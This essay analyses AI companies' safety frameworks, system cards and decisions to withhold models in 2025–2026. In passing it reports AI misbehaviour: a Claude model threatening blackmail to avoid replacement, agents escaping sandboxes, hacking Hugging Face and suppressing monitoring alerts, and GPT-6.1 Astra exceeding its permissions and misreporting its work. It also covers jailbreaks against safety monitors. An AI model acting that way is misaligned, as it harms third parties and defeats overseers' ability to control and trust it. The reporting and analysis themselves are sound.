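Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and it presents this as a race to the top. If companies copy one another's safeguards, they may also copy retreats, as Williams and Freund fear. OpenAI's clause on rivals came ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic did not start the trend of retreating.

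Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own argument required. They also suggested promises that would put it at little competitive disadvantage, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left those out.

### Rules written before anyone knew what they would require

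Anthropic's other defence is that it knew too little when it wrote the early rules. It recalls that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. The company specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood the risks better. It then found that fixed thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that some of the planned protections might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level in RAND's own security scheme was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

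This explanation is convincing for some of the changes. Anthropic originally wanted to test models with a sixfold safety margin, so that it would have warning well before a model became dangerous. It later admitted that nobody could calculate such a margin with confidence. Keeping the number would have implied more precision than the tests had.

Not knowing how to make a model safe is a weaker excuse for abandoning the promise to pause, because the promise was meant for that situation. A company in that position has a reason to wait, and Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to. Anthropic learned that the safeguards might be unattainable and that governments were slow to act. This made the promise harder to keep, but it was not evidence that the models were less dangerous than the company had thought.

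A better argument for changing the rule is that a company has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would require very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications, and the remarks about Opus 4.6 show how much judgement such decisions involve. With less at stake, staff may be more willing to report a dangerous capability. But because the policy no longer requires a halt, the benefit to the public depends on what someone does with the report.

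### Whether a promise that a company can revise binds it

Critics say Anthropic presented the old promise as firmer than it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the old text clearly read as unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to act only when others did, the commenter argued, it could have written that.

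Karnofsky partly agreed. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anyone who joined the company, invested in it or argued against regulation because of the promise had relied on a commitment that was weaker than it appeared.

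Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the new policy. They saw three choices for a company that could not meet its own standard. It could pause, which they had never thought likely. It could invoke the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk its model added. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more information instead, which they considered the most honest course. Their comparison is persuasive if a pause was unlikely, but in that case the original promise was worth much less than Anthropic's description suggested.

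A revisable promise can still have some force, because publicly breaking or rewriting it damages a company's reputation and staff can cite it in internal arguments. In May 2025 that was enough to get classifiers and new security controls built, but it was not enough to preserve the requirement for security against states, or the pause that would have followed from failing to meet it. On this record, Anthropic kept to its policy when it considered the burden reasonable and revised the policy before the burden became prohibitive. This fits Amodei's account of sincere intentions under competitive pressure better than it fits a policy written purely for show, but it gives the public little protection in the most dangerous cases.

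Legislation may make such policies harder to ignore. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But Anthropic meets that requirement through a separate document and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

The policy also doesn't guarantee the public advance warning of a change. Anthropic must publish a revised version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could relax a rule and release a model under the new version that same day. A fixed notice period would prevent that, as would a rule that each model stays under the policy in force when its training began. Either one would still let Anthropic correct mistakes for later models.

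## Safety reports published with new models

A threshold policy has no effect unless someone tests each new model and decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Companies publish part of that work in a system card, usually on the day of release. Critics compare these cards with the companies' promises. Three disputes in 2025 and 2026 began over what a card contained or the lack of one.

### What a system card contains

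OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the same day. The card begins with tests of whether the model produces forbidden content in conversation, although OpenAI says it doesn't think these results reflect the real risks of a coding model. Most of the rest covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and the safeguards against them.

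OpenAI ran three cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. One, the Cyber Range, required the model to carry out a whole attack on an imitation network, and the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considered reaching all three necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's threshold policy. Because OpenAI could not rule out High capability, it applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

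OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a monitor that screens conversations, and required identity checks for frequent users of the riskier cyber functions. Red-teamers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six, each of which got past the monitor on all six test requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on 78% of a different set of requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided not to hold back the launch over its red-teamers' jailbreaks because it had other layers of protection, and it promised to fix the weaknesses.

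### When a report can still affect the decision

A safety report can inform a release only if executives see it before they decide. A card published on launch day comes too late, but it may summarise earlier work. OpenAI says the section on cyber safeguards publicly summarises an internal report, which its Safety Advisory Group used to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The tests appear to have had some influence on the terms of the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately open full access through its API, which would let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI also put high-risk cyber uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted security professionals. These limits match the danger OpenAI had been testing for, and customers could see whether they were in place.

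Internal deployment is harder to influence from outside. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex when its system card came out, so readers who thought the internal safeguards were inadequate could object only after that use had begun.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free and published nothing about its safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the American government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

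Google later published a card, but in late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments, as Fortune (2025) reported. They called the card "minimal" and objected that it lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part. In a statement quoted by TIME, Lord Browne warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

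Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that AISI received the model only after the March release. AISI's results therefore could not have informed the decision to release it, though they could have led Google to restrict the model later.

Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for a late report, because anyone could use the model for free. The label might have justified a shorter report, or a release to a few testers before the report was finished. Still, the delay doesn't show that Google skipped its own tests before the release, and the Seoul promise to report publicly, as Fortune describes it, had no deadline. The lawmakers asked Google to set one for future models.

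About eight weeks before the letter, a member of Parliament asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark wrote in her answer of 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

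OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers misalignment, the risk that a model will deceive its developers, sabotage their research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

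OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was ambiguous. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

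Much of the critics' evidence came from OpenAI itself. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the safeguards. It also said that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on those safeguards, because the monitoring was not in real time and so could not prevent harm.

OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same system card includes some evidence of such autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the Cyber Range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. These findings don't prove that the model had the autonomy OpenAI's rule refers to. But OpenAI applied safeguards because it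 was uncertain about the model's cyber capability, and left safeguards out even though it was also uncertain about the model's autonomy.

There is a sensible argument for OpenAI's reading, since a model that can't work independently for long is less able to sabotage its developer. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its interpretation on launch day and said it would clarify the framework later. Anyone who had relied on the framework before the launch could reasonably have expected the safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented them.

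### California's disclosure law

The accusation mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, called it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The law requires companies to publish and follow safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, which, according to Nolan, are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

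No regulator appears to have published a finding on the alleged breach. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different event, a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 did not cover that attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, called this a mistake.

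Even where SB 53 applies, the company chooses the promises it must keep. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asked a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. This gives developers a reason to write vague plans. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic did so. According to Gallagher, the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

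The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies of this size. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who thinks the law's flexibility may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason for lawmakers not to specify individual tests, but it doesn't explain why a company should decide what its own ambiguous wording means.

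### Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026

A week after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

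Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. On 19 February, seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence for that.

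Even if the first reply were correct, it would not settle the matter, because Google's rule depends on performance. Much better answers affect a user in the same way whether the company has trained a new model or given the old one more time to think. However, the comparison with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro may exaggerate what the update added, because Deep Think already existed. A higher score on abstract puzzles is a reason to repeat the biology and hacking tests, but it doesn't establish that the model has become more dangerous in those areas. Google had done something like this retesting by its second reply, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders could not see the results.

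xAI also argued that a rule did not apply to a particular product. Its policy of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

### Why a better safety score may not mean a safer model

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They compared 26 chat models in three steps:

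1. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

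The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, it is 90% if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours. The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant greater safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
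| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

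For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked models much as another test of general ability would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. A developer could use such benchmarks for safetywashing just by training a larger model.

Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how this can happen. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

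- first model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09
- second model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The first model appears much better calibrated only because it is more accurate. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation with accuracy among chat models fell from 95.5% to 20.1%.

They also found that Google DeepMind had reported scores from part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety result, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The scores came from questions whose answers are clear from the text, which BBQ's creators meant as a contrast to the ambiguous ones.

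If a benchmark correlates highly with capabilities, its score can't show whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. The benchmark still has value, since people benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The negative correlations may be the most useful for release decisions, because they identify risks that tended to grow as models improved.

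These figures describe models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and later work suggests that the correlations depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation between capability and its measure of misalignment was −0.45 (−45% in Ren and colleagues' notation) for the original 21 models but only −0.16 for an expanded set of 40. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety from one company to another, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety. One jailbreak test no longer distinguished between many models, because 11 of the 22 tested refused every request.

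*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes another way to check a safety benchmark, by instructing a model to adopt different personality traits. If the model's safety score changes while its general knowledge score stays the same, the benchmark is probably measuring something besides capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a newer model may be less safe because it can do more. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was not capable enough to help design a weapon, no matter how badly its developers had trained it.

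### Alarming findings as advertising and as evidence

Some critics think companies publish frightening results because the results make a model look powerful. The Chinese technology outlet LeiTech makes this argument about a test in which Anthropic's Claude, working for a fictional company, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic published the result when it launched the model, and media worldwide covered it. LeiTech compares such reports to the benchmark scores that phone makers show off at product launches, and thinks the strategy is deliberate.

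Publishing a safety report at launch is poor evidence that the report is marketing, because Google's critics wanted the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report's findings are better evidence. A high score in simulated hacking may impress a customer, but it is hard to see the commercial appeal of six universal jailbreaks or of internal monitoring that can't prevent harm. OpenAI published both kinds of finding in the same card, and the unfavorable ones helped the Midas Project accuse it of breaking the law.

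Published findings can also be cited in lawsuits against the company that released them. In California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to its detailed technical reports as part of its response.

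Publishing less also carries a legal risk, though executives at other companies might conclude that it is safer. Bonta accuses OpenAI of not being transparent, and his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An alarming report can attract customers and still be useful to the public, whatever the company's reason for publishing it.

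### What developers leave out

The developer decides which tests to run and how much to publish about them. OpenAI left details of its cyber safeguards out of the public card because they could help attackers. That is reasonable, but readers then have to trust the company's judgement that the full report supported the launch. OpenAI also did not specify what result would have stopped the release. The discovery of six universal jailbreaks did not stop it, and readers can't tell whether a larger number would have.

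A large total of testing hours can also mislead readers who don't check which models were tested. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours on OpenAI's conversation monitor, but they worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI disclosed this and thought the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was unlikely to change the results much.

LeiTech complains that companies write at length about dramatic scenarios and neglect everyday harms, such as fraudsters who clone a relative's voice to steal someone's savings. Even an honest report on every test a developer ran can omit harms it never tested for.

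Companies could close most of these gaps at little cost. OpenAI dated its red-teaming to December 2025 and January 2026 but did not say when it approved the launch. If companies published their approval dates and the date each major test finished, readers could at least check whether the results arrived in time to affect the decision.

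## Models withheld or released to a few

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most of its customers could not use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a card without selling the model. Cases like this are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that companies choose safety measures for their low cost, because a company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, and each week of delay gives competitors time to catch up.

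The usual precedent for withholding a model is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI was worried because it did not know what effects machine-written text would have. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though Mowshowitz thinks the worry was reasonable at the time. Anthropic had a more specific worry, that Mythos could break into computers.

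### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the founding organisations. More than 40 other organisations got access, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported.

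Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted the software industry to have time to prepare. According to hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic monitored partners' conversations for misuse but did not block any. Blocking would have kept partners from using the model to find flaws in their own software, because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers.

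Anthropic set no date for a wider release. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic's statement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but eventually wanted customers to use "Mythos-class models" safely. Anthropic released such models in June, about two months after the announcement, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had first had Mythos-class models in February. Measured from then, the delay was about four months, though ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway.

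Anthropic sells the wider release as Fable and keeps the name Mythos for the version offered to vetted organisations. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a less capable Opus model, while Mythos relaxes those limits. Anthropic has moved from withholding a model to withholding some of its functions, which costs much less because most customers never need them.

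### Were its hacking abilities exceptional?

If Mythos was no better at hacking than its competitors, the restriction looks much more like advertising. Most of the early evidence of its hacking ability came from Anthropic. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reported that Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. But the programmers who maintain the software can check whether such flaws exist.

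Some outsiders found the evidence convincing. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Mowshowitz admitted he was taking Anthropic's word, but reasoned that a false claim would quickly have backfired because the company had shown many bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model. The warnings show that officials took the claim seriously, but not that they had measured the model's abilities themselves.

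There was also disagreement about whether Mythos's general ability had risen unusually fast. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that Mythos scored above the trend of earlier Claude models. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models and saw no acceleration, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that comparison was meaningful. Both sides were measuring general ability rather than hacking in particular. Mowshowitz thought the rise in general ability was about what a larger model should bring, but that it was still enough to make Mythos's cyber skills frightening.

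Anthropic expected other developers to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, since Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China. If the assessment is right, Mythos was much less exceptional by autumn than it had been in April, and the partners' head start lasted a few months.

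### What the delay cost Anthropic

The net cost of withholding a model is what the company would have gained from a general release minus what it gained without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers would have spent 100 on the new model. If they spend 60 on the company's older models instead, selected partners pay 10 for early access, and the company earns 20 from other customers by using the spare chips, the net cost is 10. If the customers go to a competitor and the chips sit idle, the company gets only the partners' 10, and the net cost is 90.

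Anthropic's sales grew very fast while most customers waited for Mythos. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.29 billion for the first half, so first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters the filing covers. Anthropic could clearly afford the delay, but neither these figures nor any other public data show how much more it would have sold with Mythos on the market.

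Partners paid for some of their access. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. The credits equal less than 1% of one quarter's revenue, and they cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices include a profit. How much partners spent beyond the credits is unknown.

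The shortage of computing power probably further reduced the cost of withholding Mythos. Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for having too little computing power to offer such models to the public. Customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. If all its chips were in use, selling Mythos widely would have meant selling less of something else, so withholding it lost the company only the difference in earnings.

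Anthropic was also buying computing capacity during these months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an April agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October. A June release therefore fits both explanations, because Anthropic was getting more chips while it finished its safeguards. Knowing how much a chip earned running Mythos and running Opus would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic hasn't published those figures.

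Withholding Mythos also protected Anthropic from lawsuits. In its IPO filing, the company acknowledged that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance might be inadequate (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital in April, Anthropic could have owed very large damages. Nobody outside the company can estimate that financial risk, but a business with no special concern for safety would also have wanted to avoid it.

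Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode, and he listed the delay among nine decisions he described as commercially costly but good for safety. He had an obvious reason to stress the commercial cost, but the claim is plausible because a four-month delay would shorten a lead of several months, at least among products on sale. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over three months in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of some of the company's later models and to stronger competition.

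### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but held back some of its cyber functions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

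This probably cost OpenAI little. It lost sales only from customers who wanted those functions and could not get approval, and it could still sell them everything else. OpenAI might even profit from selling vetted access as a separate product. There are no public figures for how many customers it turned away or what approved customers pay.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks involve tampering with software that other organisations depend on. Refusing dangerous requests helps prevent customers from misusing the model, but it doesn't prevent attacks that no customer asked for.

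### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

That second problem contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release the next version. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned an October launch but found that the model went beyond its permitted tasks and, in some tests, misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Mint explains that OpenAI wanted the model to keep going when a task became difficult, but a more persistent model was more likely to carry on without permission.

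Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on work without human help. OpenAI gave up a flagship product shortly before its annual developer conference when it cancelled the model. The stated reason also made for bad publicity, since few customers want an assistant that conceals what it has done.

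The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of concern for public safety. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a defective product, and a company might withhold it just to protect its customers and reputation. The cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would withhold a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

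OpenAI also had something else to sell. Just after the cancellation it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for how it compared with GPT-6 Astra:

- Sol's standard price was about one-fifth of Astra's.
- Sol matched Astra on DeepSWE, a coding test.
- On a test of using a computer, Sol came within 2.1 percentage points at about one-seventh of the cost per task.
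- Sol failed a safety test of computer use 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Astra and 17.4% for the previous Sol.

These comparisons are with the Astra model already on the market, so they don't show how close Sol came to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could choose between two strong OpenAI models, which must have limited the loss, but those who switched to Sol might have paid much less per task. Calculating the net cost would require OpenAI's sales forecast for the cancelled model and what the company had spent on training it, neither of which is public.

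### Gemini 4 Argon's two weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to governments and selected partners. Google's Fairwind programme vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids resale, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

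The restriction cost Google at most about two weeks of sales, and probably less, because some customers would have bought later. Google was also charging an introductory price of half the normal rate until 30 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The limited start did not slow Google much, since it had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). From outside, two weeks of restricted access looks much like an ordinary trial with early customers. It would count for more as a safety measure if Google published what it tested during that time and what result would have prolonged the restriction.

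The table gives a rough estimate for each case, based on this evidence.

| | Time withheld | Available meanwhile | Likely net cost | Main missing figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | About four months | Opus models | Possibly large, but reduced by scarce chips | Earnings per chip for Mythos and Opus |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | Restricted from launch | The rest of the model | Probably small | Demand for those functions |
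| GPT-6.1 Astra | October launch cancelled | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Uncertain | Forecast sales and training cost |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About two weeks | Earlier Gemini models | Small | Sales that Google lost rather than postponed |

### A sacrifice, an advertisement or both

Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful". Readers can easily infer one from the other, because a model that can find flaws in every major operating system must be very good with code. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision an unusual stance that could pay off in the long run. Anthropic's valuation rose from around $380 billion in April to $965 billion after a funding round in May. However, growth in its annualised revenue, from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion, could explain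 much of that increase without Mythos.

Some evidence counts against marketing as the only explanation. Anthropic did not disclose until October that the models had been ready in February, although revealing the longer delay in April would have made a better story. Tech Trenches, which is generally hostile to the company, observed that the only mention of the four-month delay was a defensive post on X, months later. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, in its stock market filing, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

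Amodei's account and the advertising account can both be true. Anthropic may have lost sales in spring and gained customers by summer because the restriction had made the model famous. Restricting a model is better evidence of its power than of its developer's motives. A company with a mediocre model could not run a program like Project Glasswing for long, because the partners' own security staff would notice. But if the model were excellent, a company with little interest in safety could easily run one because it had too few chips for a wider release.

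Another problem with the deflection explanation is that Mythos attracted scrutiny. A few weeks after the announcement, Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that powerful newcomers in Washington had begun to pay attention to advanced AI and its risks. He thought policymakers might finally have stopped denying the problem. He also cited an interview in which David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, seemed to favour a staggered release for models like Mythos. An executive hoping to keep the government away would not have wanted this attention. But much of it concerned who should be allowed to use a finished model, and a company can restrict outside access without changing what it trains or how its own staff use the model.

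### What the companies did with the models themselves

Anthropic's system card for Mythos describes a test in which the model escaped its sandbox and a researcher found out from an unexpected email, as Big Technology recounts. Anthropic also interviewed the people involved to find out whether AI had helped produce the gains in Mythos, and concluded that the advances it could identify came from human research. Mowshowitz points out that this review covered only past work, and that the effect of using Mythos on later models would not show up for some months.

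The four-month delay therefore applied to customers, but not necessarily to Anthropic's researchers. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, but that figure doesn't show how much Mythos wrote during the delay. If Anthropic was using Mythos heavily, it gave up part of its lead in products but kept or even extended its lead in research. The 14-day rule that Amodei announced in November would have made only a small difference. If it had applied in February, researchers could still have begun using Mythos to improve its successors more than three months before the public got access.

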